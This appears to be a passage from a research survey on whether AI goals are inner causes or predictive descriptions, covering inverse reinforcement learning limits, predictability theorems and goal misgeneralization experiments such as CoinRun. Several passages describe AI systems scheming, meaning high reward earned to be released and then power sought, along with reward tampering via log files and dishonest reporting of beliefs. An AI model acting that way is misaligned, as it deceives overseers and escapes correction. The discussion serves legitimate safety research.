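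Shah concludes that people who attribute a goal to an agent generally mean to predict how it will act in new situations. For example, the worry that an AI system will resist shutdown is a prediction about what it will do when someone first tries to turn it off. But he also considers a less flattering account, that people describe a system by its goal only because they have no better model of it. For example, OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, learned by playing against itself. Anyone who knows this can predict that it will cope badly with tricks that never came up in those games. Assuming that it is trying to win would not reveal this weakness.

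Shah raised a related objection three years later, in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a post about Dennett. The post defended the idea that an agent is a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. Shah mostly agreed with this as an account of the ordinary concept of agency, but he did not think it could support arguments about AI risk. The stance may have worked in every observed case, but none of those cases involved human extinction. Shah thought that any reason to trust the stance when it predicts that a system will cause extinction had to come from elsewhere, such as details of the system's mechanism, trends in experiments, or the kinds of solution that training tends to favour.

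A realist can combine Shah's two points into an argument:

1. People attribute goals to AI systems to predict what those systems will do in new circumstances.
2. A system's record fits several goals, as well as descriptions that mention no goal, and these disagree about new circumstances.
3. The record alone therefore gives no reason to expect that a goal which fits it will also predict new behaviour.
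4. What a system does in new circumstances depends on those circumstances and on the internal process that turns its inputs into actions.
5. If something in that process has been steering the system towards a goal, and still works in the new circumstances, the system will keep acting towards that goal. If there is no such thing, any further success of the goal attribution will be luck.
6. A goal attribution is therefore a reliable guide to new circumstances only if something inside the system plays the part of the goal.
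7. A correct goal attribution must be a reliable guide to new circumstances, since that is what people use it for.
8. A goal attribution is therefore correct only if something inside the system plays the part of the goal.

An instrumentalist might reject the third step because a short description that fits a long record is unlikely to fit it by chance. The realist can reply that this assumes that whatever produced the system tends to produce systems with short descriptions, which the record alone doesn't show. The minimax program and the lookup table have the same record, but the simpler description of it, that the player is trying to win, is wrong about the table once the rules change.

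The second half of the fifth step is more doubtful. If a pharmacist controls the parcel robot by radio, the robot will treat white-labelled medicine correctly, and not by luck, but the goal is in the pharmacist. A realist can answer that the system to study is the robot and the pharmacist together. A robot might also have thousands of unrelated reactions that all serve the goal because training covered thousands of situations. A realist who counts the whole collection as an inner goal can keep the fifth step, but it becomes nearly trivial. A realist who requires a single pattern has to admit that goal attributions can sometimes be reliable without one.

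jbkjr replied to Shah that the intentional stance isn't limited to explaining cases people have already observed, so an observer can also require its predictions to hold out of distribution. To meet that standard, the observer will want a model that closely matches the causes of the system's behaviour, and will need further assumptions about how the system thinks and what its training favours. But jbkjr regarded these as assumptions about why the stance keeps working, not as a replacement for it as an account of what an agent is. Shah agreed with all of this.

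On this reply, inner causes explain why a goal attribution predicts well, but the attribution is still correct because it predicts well. An instrumentalist can therefore accept that every correct attribution has a matching inner cause, just as a doctor can accept that every fever has a cause and still define fever by a thermometer reading. The argument does give an instrumentalist who wants to predict new behaviour a strong reason to care about inner causes.

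### Motives that look the same in training

Mallen and Shlegeris describe a case where this matters for safety. In their behavioural selection model, training strengthens some cognitive patterns and weakens others according to the behaviour they cause. They apply the model to an AI system that learns to write code. On each task, the system's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a second network's score for the result. Some of the tests contain mistakes, so the system can sometimes earn more by passing a faulty test than by writing good code.

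Very different motives could earn the highest reward here. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer wants something beyond training, such as to make as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It needs power to do that, so it earns high reward to get developers to release it with its motives intact. A "kludge" is a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing whatever tests are present and pleasing the second network. If all three pursue their goals perfectly, they submit equally successful code and exploit the same faulty tests.

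Mallen and Shlegeris expect reward-seekers, schemers and kludges to behave differently after release. A reward-seeker will probably keep doing whatever the incentives around it favour, which makes it easier to control in one respect, although it could still be dangerous. A schemer will try to gain lasting power, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. A kludge's behaviour depends on its parts. It might act much as it did in training, or take over the world if it got the chance.

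Developers may be able to tell some of these motives apart before release. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers make a believable offer of high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A system that wants influence after release will try to hide that motive. New opportunities can also help distinguish motives. A system that wants to raise the reward number stored in a log file looks like a reward-seeker while it can do this only by passing tests. If it gets the chance to edit the file, it may do so even though that earns it no actual reward.

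The comparison is idealised. Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect training to produce perfectly rewarded behaviour, and a schemer might give itself away by trying to escape or by working badly on purpose. The model also leaves out changes of motive that might come from a system's own reflection or from ideas spreading between AI systems after release. Still, motives help predict people's behaviour in much the same way. Evolution shaped human motives in conditions very unlike modern life, yet someone with a strong taste for risk is more likely than others to become an entrepreneur, an extreme athlete or a criminal.

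Both sides can use the example. Mallen and Shlegeris state that, in their model, describing an AI system as having motives is a way to predict its outputs from its inputs and does not imply any mechanism that resembles a motive, which an instrumentalist can accept. But if a reward-seeker and a schemer act differently on the same input after release, for reasons other than chance, they must have differed internally all along. This supports the realist's claim that there was an inner fact to find, though it does not show that the fact takes the form of a goal.

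### Block's machine

Philosophers have also imagined pretenders who, unlike a schemer, never give themselves away. Hilary Putnam described people who feel pain but never show it, and argued that perfect actors could behave as if they were in pain without feeling any. Ned Block then asked whether a machine could behave intelligently in every situation without being intelligent. He acknowledged that this seems impossible at first, because it is hard to see how anything unintelligent could pretend so well.

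Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation with a judge. Its programmers have recorded every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies all make sense. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds the recorded conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine answers sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of everything it says, including its jokes.

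Block was writing about intelligence, but a similar argument applies to goals. Suppose that Aunt Bertha wants to finish the test and go home. A judge who attributes that wish to the machine can predict its replies as well as Aunt Bertha's own. A realist will deny that the machine wants to go home, because it contains only recorded sentences and a procedure for matching them. Instrumentalists have to accept that it has the wish or find another reason to deny it. The conversation itself might provide one. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, shows that it is unintelligent.

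If Block is right, even complete knowledge of how a system would behave does not settle what it is like inside. This doesn't affect prediction within the one-hour limit the programmers chose, because the machine will answer as Aunt Bertha would. After that, a judge who has seen only the conversation will expect Aunt Bertha to keep talking, while someone who has seen the recordings knows that they will run out. Block also accepts that the machine could not discuss events after its programmers finished, unless they added to it. Knowing what is inside the machine helps most with inputs its programmers did not provide for, as with the lookup table when the rules of tic-tac-toe changed.

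The size of the machine also matters when predicting real systems. Block considers an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour might contain a hundred such sentences, which would give (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block says his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence. But a real system that gives good answers to a vast range of unforeseen questions can't have stored them all, so it must be working them out from something more compact. An observer therefore has some reason to expect good answers to further questions, but can't tell from this what the system's goals are.

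### The frog and the fly

Realists also have difficulty saying what an inner goal is aimed at. In a passage that Belrose and Pope quote, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gives the example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where the frog lives, the small black dots that move through the air are usually flies, so a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots will snap at the same things and eat equally well. Natural selection cannot favour one over the other, which leaves it unclear what the frog is aiming at. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it also arises for the parcel robot, whose rewards cannot favour medicine over red labels.

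Fodor took this as a reason to reject the theory of natural selection. Alex Rosenberg thought he should instead have given up the assumption that the frog has a goal with an exact content. Rosenberg (2012), in *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, argues that nature has no real purposes, only chains of causes that look purposeful to people, and that only natural selection could have produced this appearance. He concedes that Fodor shows teleosemantics cannot work as an analysis of content. On that theory, the content of the frog's fly-snapping circuit consists in facts about how evolution and learning shaped it. But Rosenberg thinks its failure is a disaster only for someone who assumes that the frog's goal has an exact content.

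*Darwin and Disjunction*, a reply to Fodor, disputes the claim that selection leaves a representation's content open. It argues that a representation counts as the solution to an evolutionary problem only under some descriptions, and adds that branches of biology such as foraging theory, which studies how animals find food, depend on choosing the right descriptions. On this view, a biologist has a good reason to describe the frog as representing food, because the frog's problem was to get nourishment, and an object doesn't nourish a frog by being black and dot-shaped. This might settle what the frog's circuit is for, but it doesn't settle what the frog will do if someone throws a black pellet past it.

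Belrose and Pope use the frog to argue against goal realism. In their view, evolution only had to produce frogs that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet, not frogs with a precisely correct inner goal. They hold that such frogs are aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice. This seems right for a frog that stays in its pond, but an AI developer also has to worry about situations that were unlikely in training, where the difference between flies and black dots can matter a great deal.

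A realist can give up the claim that goals have exact contents and still hold that they are inner causes. Whether the frog snaps at the pellet depends on how its circuit works, not on whether "fly" or "black dot" is the right word for what the circuit represents. The frog will snap if the circuit responds only to size, darkness and movement, but not if it also requires the smell of a fly. A researcher who had traced the circuit could predict which will happen without settling which word is right. Some of the remaining vagueness is also harmless, because if an AI system were clearing forests to breed flies, people would have the same reason to stop it whether it wanted flies or black dots.

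Vagueness is a more serious problem when nothing inside the system determines how its goal applies to a new case. Kokotajlo points out that two friends who profess the same values may disagree sharply about strange thought experiments in a philosophy class. One student's answer might even depend on the teacher's wording or on a film the student saw the day before. He thinks AI systems may similarly have consistent goals in situations like those they trained on, but behave unpredictably, though still competently, in very different ones. A researcher could then correctly identify the goal inside a system and still be unable to predict what the system would do in those situations.

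## How much past behaviour reveals about future behaviour

Researchers have proved several results about what an observer can learn from behaviour alone. Most assume unlimited data, so the limits they set would remain however long the observer watched.

### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the search for a reward that would explain a given policy, which reverses the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding a policy that maximises a given reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

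In the simplest version, a system moves between a fixed number of states and chooses an action in each. R lists the reward for every state. P_a gives the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state if the system takes action a, and P_π gives the same probabilities under the system's own policy. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. As Amin and Singh (2016) restate the result in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a:

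(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the system can expect from each state onwards. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other action.

Many different rewards make the observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because a system that gains nothing from any outcome can't do better by acting differently. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. That excludes the zero reward, but it is not evidence that the chosen reward is right.

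Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes what the system will do. In Amin and Singh's example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Other ambiguities do affect behaviour. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on a square y and pass through it whenever a shortest path allows. Both possibilities fit everything the agent does in that maze. But in another maze, where x is much farther away than y, an agent that values y may go to y instead.

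### Choosing the test environments

Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can redesign the environment at will can quickly remove this second kind of ambiguity. Suppose the observer builds an environment that sorts 1,000 states into pairs. In each state, one action keeps the system where it is and another moves it to the partner state, so the system's choice shows which of the two it values more. One experiment tests all 500 pairs and halves the list of candidates for the most valued state. The observer can find that state in ten experiments and the least valued one in ten more.

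In each remaining state, the observer then lets the system choose between staying there and entering a lottery between the best and worst states. If the system chooses the lottery, the observer lowers the chance of the best state in the next experiment, and if it stays, the observer raises that chance. Each experiment tests every remaining state at once and halves the remaining uncertainty about its reward. After seven more experiments, or 27 in all, the observer knows every reward to within 1 per cent of the difference between the worst and the best. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will accept.

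Real observers usually have fewer options. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only add or remove walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5, even for the best of the many combinations of maze and method they tried.

The proof also depends on strong assumptions. The main ones are that the system sees its whole environment, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that the observer can design those environments and watch the system in them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), who list these assumptions in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, consider them unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Perfect generalisation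 is the hardest to grant in a dispute about new situations, because it assumes an answer to what the observer wanted to find out, which is whether a goal carries over from one environment to another. Yet the observer can combine evidence from 27 environments only if the same reward governs the system in all of them.

### Separating goals from mistakes

A perfect agent never makes mistakes, so an observer can read its choices as preferences. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the agent is perfect. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that any reward can fit any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce π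 regardless.

An observer might hope to exclude such pairs by preferring simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By that measure, three of the simplest pairs are absurd:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that always produces π;
- a reward of 1 for doing what π does in each state and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the largest immediate reward;
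- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the action with the smallest immediate reward.

Describing any of these takes little more than describing the policy itself. A pair that people would find reasonable, with recognisable aims and specific human biases, takes longer to describe. Every reasonable pair has an opposite that is about as simple, in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. For example, the parcel robot could want medicine cold and be good at keeping it cold, or want it warm and always choose the worst way to warm it. The argument is only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and computer scientists have not agreed on which languages count as reasonable.

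How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to do. Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind a machine that learns what people want in order to help them, and such a machine could do great harm if it concluded that people want the opposite of what they actually want. For prediction, the reversal makes no difference. A robot that wants warm medicine and always acts against its wishes will keep refrigerating medicine in every new post room, just like a robot that wants cold medicine and acts on its wishes. An instrumentalist can treat the two descriptions as one goal attribution in different words, while a realist will say that at most one of them is true.

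The second pair on the list does affect prediction. It rewards particular actions in particular states, which implies that the system will repeat its old actions even if someone changes what they lead to. The tic-tac-toe program with a lookup table did this when the rules changed. Preferring the simplest pair therefore won't lead an observer to expect a flexible agent.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they already share such assumptions. Dennett's intentional stance also makes an assumption of this kind, that the agent is rational. Assuming rationality works well for people and animals, but that is only weak evidence that it would work for a neural network.

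### When the observer's model is slightly wrong

In practice, observers assume some fixed connection between reward and behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the three most common assumptions. The first is that the system always acts optimally. The second, called Boltzmann rationality, is that it chooses better actions more often, with the probability of action a in state s proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the system could expect after taking that action, and β sets how strongly it favours better actions. The third is that the system trades off reward against keeping its actions random.

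If an observer assumes that a system acts optimally, any departure from that assumption can lead them to infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies. Under the Boltzmann assumption, the inferred reward will still have the right optimal policies as long as the system's most frequent action in each state is the best one. But if the reward must also rank all other policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the value of β.

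None of the three is robust to a wrong assumption about how much an agent discounts later rewards. Suppose a robot halves the value of a reward for each step of delay. It will take a reward of 1 now over a reward of 3 two steps later, because it counts the later one as 0.75. An observer who assumes that the robot doesn't discount will conclude that it values the later reward at no more than 1. If the robot can then choose between the two rewards without any delay, it will prefer the one worth 3, which the observer would not expect.

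Errors about how actions lead to outcomes cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate also show that even when the assumption about behaviour is correct, the inferred reward is guaranteed to have the right optimal policies from a new starting position, but not when actions have new effects. These results concern exact agreement, and the 2022 paper suggests that a nearly correct discount would presumably give a nearly correct answer. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

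### When the goal is known

An observer also needs to know what a system believes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a drone that could deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even the pizza drone is dangerous if its map marks a highway as the delivery address. Someone who sees it put a pizza down in traffic can't tell from that alone whether its map or its goal is wrong.

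Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats a system's world model as known and tries to infer its goal. In the main results of *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), the observer instead knows what the system is trying to maximise but not its world model. The observer also knows that the system always chooses what it expects to be best, and wants to predict what it will do in an environment where nobody has watched it.

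The world model is represented as a structural causal model, which lists the relevant variables and gives a rule that sets each one's value from other variables and hidden factors. An intervention replaces one of the rules. For example, a drug that holds a patient's blood pressure at a fixed level replaces the rule for blood pressure with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged.

The system is grounded in its training environment if its model is right about the effects of every decision there:

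P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

V stands for all the observed variables, P_d for their actual probabilities when the system takes decision d, and P̂_d for the probabilities in the system's model. The assumption that P̂_d matches P_d is strong, but a system might come close to meeting it after long training by trial and error. The observer also knows P_d, which requires that the system has sometimes tried each decision.

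Let σ be a change in the environment and c the situation in which the system has to decide. The preference gap between decisions d and d* is the difference between the average utilities that the system expects from them:

Δ(d > d*) = Ê[Y | do(σ, d), c] − Ê[Y | do(σ, d*), c]

Y is the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Ê is an average calculated in the system's own model. If the gap is positive, the system prefers d. The observer can't calculate the gap, but can calculate its lowest value across all models compatible with the record. If that value is positive, the system will not choose d*.

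Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two possible decisions, the two definitions are equivalent. Weak predictability could be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Z measures the patient's blood pressure and is either 0 or 1. Y is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. The hidden factors divide patients into five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly.

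The system has learned exactly how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. The hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The table gives two world models, A and B, that the system might have learned. Each entry shows first whether treatment 0 would work, then whether treatment 1 would.

| Patient type | Usual Z | Both models, in training | Model A, Z fixed at 1 | Model B, Z fixed at 1 |
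|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
| 2 | 0 | No, yes | No, no | Yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | Yes, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | No, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| Success rate | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

In training, the two models agree about every patient, so no amount of data from the old hospital could distinguish them. Under both, treatment 1 is the better choice on average. When the second drug fixes Z at 1, treatment 1 is still better under model A, by 0.8 to 0.2, but treatment 0 is better under model B, by 0.8 to 0.4. The observer knows the system's goal and that it will pursue that goal perfectly, but can't tell which treatment it will choose.

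The table also shows that the uncertainty comes from the three types of patients who always had Z = 0. Nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment when Z is 1, so a compatible model can include any response. Patients of types 1 and 4 already had Z = 1, so the drug changes nothing for them and both models have to treat them as before.

This is enough to calculate the lowest possible preference gaps. Types 1 and 4 make up 0.4 of all patients. Treatment 1 works for both types, and treatment 0 works only for type 4, which is 0.2 of all patients. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for everyone else while treatment 0 succeeds for them all. In the worst case for treatment 0, the reverse is true:

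min Δ(1 > 0) = 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

min Δ(0 > 1) = 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The record still provides some information. Without it, either gap could be as low as −1, but the observer now knows that the system will not expect treatment 0 to beat treatment 1 by more than 0.4, the margin in model B.

### When the record rules something out

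Bellot and colleagues generalise this calculation in their Theorem 1. Suppose that an intervention fixes Z at a value z. For each decision d, let p_d be the probability in training that Z has this value and the situation is c when the system takes that decision. Let s_d be the average utility in those cases, and let q_d be the probability that Z has some other value. A grounded system is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions, d and d*, for which:

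(s_d × p_d) / (p_d + q_d) > (s_d* × p_d* + q_d*) / (p_d* + q_d*)

The fraction on the left is the lowest average utility that the system could expect from d, and the one on the right is the highest it could expect from d*. The observer has no direct evidence about the cases counted in q_d and q_d*, so they count as failures for d and as successes for d*. In the medical example, the system has no further information c about each patient, so both denominators equal 1 and the formula gives the same sums as before.

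How predictable the system is therefore depends heavily on how common the new condition was in training. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients already had Z = 1, that 80 per cent of all patients both had Z = 1 and would respond to treatment 1, and that the corresponding figure for treatment 0 is 40 per cent. The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is then 0.8 − (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.3, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. The condition for ruling out a treatment is also exact. Whenever it fails, there are compatible models that disagree about which decision is better, as A and B do.

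Data from several environments can narrow the range. Suppose the new hospital will control both blood pressure and diet, and only 20 per cent of ordinary patients already have the combination it will impose. The observer then has no direct evidence about the other 80 per cent. If the system has also worked in a clinic that imposes the same diet, and 60 per cent of patients there have the right blood pressure, the share without direct evidence falls to 40 per cent. Theorem 2 lets the observer take the lower limit for one decision and the upper limit for the other from whichever environments give the tightest limits. The system must be grounded in all the environments for this to work, so a single world model has to fit every record.

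At the other extreme, the observer may know only that something about Z will change. Theorem 3 shows that the record then rules out nothing. For every pair of decisions, the lowest possible gap is −1, no matter what the system did in the past or how much of it people recorded. An observer who is told only that patients at the new hospital will be "different" cannot narrow down what the system might expect of them.

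Even partial information about the new environment can help. Bellot and colleagues consider a hospital with older patients, 90 per cent of whom have Z = 1, compared with 40 per cent in training. The system and the observer both know the new percentage, but not what causes the difference. Among patients with Z = 1, the lower limit is then about −0.55 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and still −1 for the reverse. The observer can't rule out either treatment from these limits, but the formula behind them is not always exact, so a system may be more predictable than they suggest.

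### Imperfect systems and proxy goals

Grounding and perfect choice are both idealisations, and relaxing them makes prediction harder. If the system's beliefs about the training environment can be wrong by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the limits in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the system notices only differences in utility above some threshold, the observer can rule out a decision only when the lowest possible gap exceeds that threshold. Causal knowledge can partly make up for this. For example, a doctor may know that another measured variable fully explains why blood pressure and recovery are correlated, which rules out some of the compatible models.

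Prediction is harder when the system may have learned a proxy goal, such as maximising its own notion of health, Y*, instead of the medical test result Y that its designers recorded. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the record provides no information about what the system will do in new conditions. Suppose instead that whenever the test shows a healthy patient in training, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the system's own measure agrees. By that measure, treatment 1 succeeds for at least 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, of all patients. But the system might also count some patients as healthy when the test does not, so in the worst case it would expect treatment 0 to succeed for everyone. Treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 could therefore be as low as 0.36 − 1, or −0.64, and treatment 0's advantage over treatment 1 could be as low as 0.9 × 0.2 − 1, or −0.82.

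These limits depend only on the correlation between the proxy and the test in training. They hold even if that correlation disappears in the new environment, because they already allow for the worst case. They are therefore safe to rely on, but often too wide for an observer to rule anything out.

### Recovering or asking for the world model

If the world model is the missing piece, an observer might try to work it out from behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this is possible for an agent that can pursue many different goals on request. The observer repeatedly gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. A competent agent tends to take the way that is more likely to succeed, so its choices reveal how probable different events are. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain state. If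 the agent can handle sequences of up to n sub-goals and its failure rate, compared with the best possible agent, is at most δ, the error in the recovered probability is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent that handles 101 sub-goals perfectly, the error in the observer's estimate is at most about 0.07. If the agent is only guaranteed to do half as well as the best possible agent, the maximum error rises only to 0.1. But if the agent considers only the immediate result of its next action, the observer can recover nothing.

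The proof assumes that the agent is competent at these goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if it is not, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy looks competent. An observer without an independent check could easily mistake that model for the true one. The recovered model describes the environment in which the agent is competent, so it helps most with predicting how the agent will pursue a new goal there. It helps less when the environment has started to work differently, as in the hospital with the second drug.

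The observer could also ask the system what it would do. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because a system's answers may not match its actions. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result, that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce a system that reports its beliefs honestly. In their example, developers train a system to answer questions about weather reports and reward the answers they judge correct. The system might learn to say what it believes or what the developers would judge to be true. If the developers make no mistakes in training, both kinds of system earn full reward, but they can give different answers about things the developers can't check.

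### What the theorems prove for each side

The medical example supports one step of the realist's argument, the claim that past behaviour alone does not determine what a system will do next. In the example, this is true even though the observer has unlimited data, knows the system's goal and can assume the system always chooses perfectly.

However, a system with model A and a system with model B both want the treatment to work and differ only in what they believe. Someone who found an inner structure that played the role of that goal would still not know which treatment the system would choose. Realism about goals does not solve this problem without an account of the system's beliefs.

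The theorems also leave open whether the world model is a real part of the system. Bellot and colleagues use causal models as a mathematical stand-in for whatever process produces the system's decisions, and they make no claim about how the system works inside. An instrumentalist can therefore accept every theorem. For an instrumentalist, model A is a compact description of what one system would do in a range of circumstances, and model B describes a system that would behave differently in some of them. Interpretationists already hold that a good interpretation has to be right about circumstances that never arose.

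The positive results are useful to an instrumentalist too, because they sometimes let an observer rule out a dangerous action without examining the system's internals. But that guarantee covers only systems that keep choosing the action that is best according to a single consistent world model. Good decisions about the old patients don't establish that the system will keep choosing this way with the new ones.

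An instrumentalist can also object that the theorems treat every compatible model alike, however contrived. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge, as a possible limitation, that their limits cover every possible behaviour without giving the probability of each. A doctor who knew how the second drug works might have good reason to think the system had learned something closer to model A than to model B, and could then make a much better forecast than the range from −0.4 upwards. That reason would have to come from medicine, the system's training or evidence about its internal workings, because A and B fit the record equally well.

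## Goal misgeneralization as the test case

The theorems show that a record can fit several goals, but not which of those goals training tends to produce or whether real systems ever competently pursue the wrong one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations that some do. A 2021 version of the work called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah proposed the current name.

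### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't do well by memorising a few sequences of moves. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

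In training, going to the end earned the same reward as getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that going to the end was easier to learn. They expect proxy goals to often be easier to learn, because a proxy may depend on simpler features than the intended goal or give the agent feedback more often.

An agent that had lost its skills would have run into enemies or got stuck. Langosco and colleagues counted this kind of failure, called a capability failure, separately. Capability failures and goal misgeneralization may need different remedies. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann consider an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. A better world model would usually make the agent more reliable, but if the reward model is biased, a better world model could make the agent better at pursuing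 the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin randomly placed in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels made the agents far less likely to miss the coin in the test. It could have failed, because countless strange policies would handle both kinds of training level and still fail on new ones. The result supports Belrose and Pope's point that counting possible goals is a poor way to predict which one a network will learn.

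A policy that can't see coins will still sometimes run into one. Langosco and colleagues measured how often by making the coin invisible. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline, so the coin seems to have had some influence on them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, and their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they found coins only by accident. The two groups used different networks, training algorithms and measures, so both results may be right, and "it ignores the coin" may describe one group's agents more accurately than the other's.

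### The wall

The coin had always been beside a wall, so the agents might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. Their behaviour in the first test fitted both descriptions because moving right always led to a wall. So Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

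Langosco and colleagues also examined the network's critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses these estimates to adjust the actor, the part that chooses actions, so that some choices become more likely. The actor and critic share a network that processes the image. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the agent then continued past it.

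The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies, although they shared most of a network and the same training. Someone looking for the agent's goal inside the network might well have started with the critic, because it scores situations, and would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. A realist can fairly reply that the critic does not choose the actions, so it does not cause them in the way a goal would. But the realist then has to show that a system's actions depend on a representation of value, not just that the system contains one.

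### Mazes, keys and chests

In the first of two maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese in training.

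In the keys-and-chests experiment, the agent moves through a maze collecting keys, and each key opens one chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

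The second maze experiment used a yellow diagonal line as the target and placed it at random. At test time the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem instead. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the red line to reach it. Whether the agent generalised correctly depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek yellow things or lines, and nothing in the training favoured one aim over the other.

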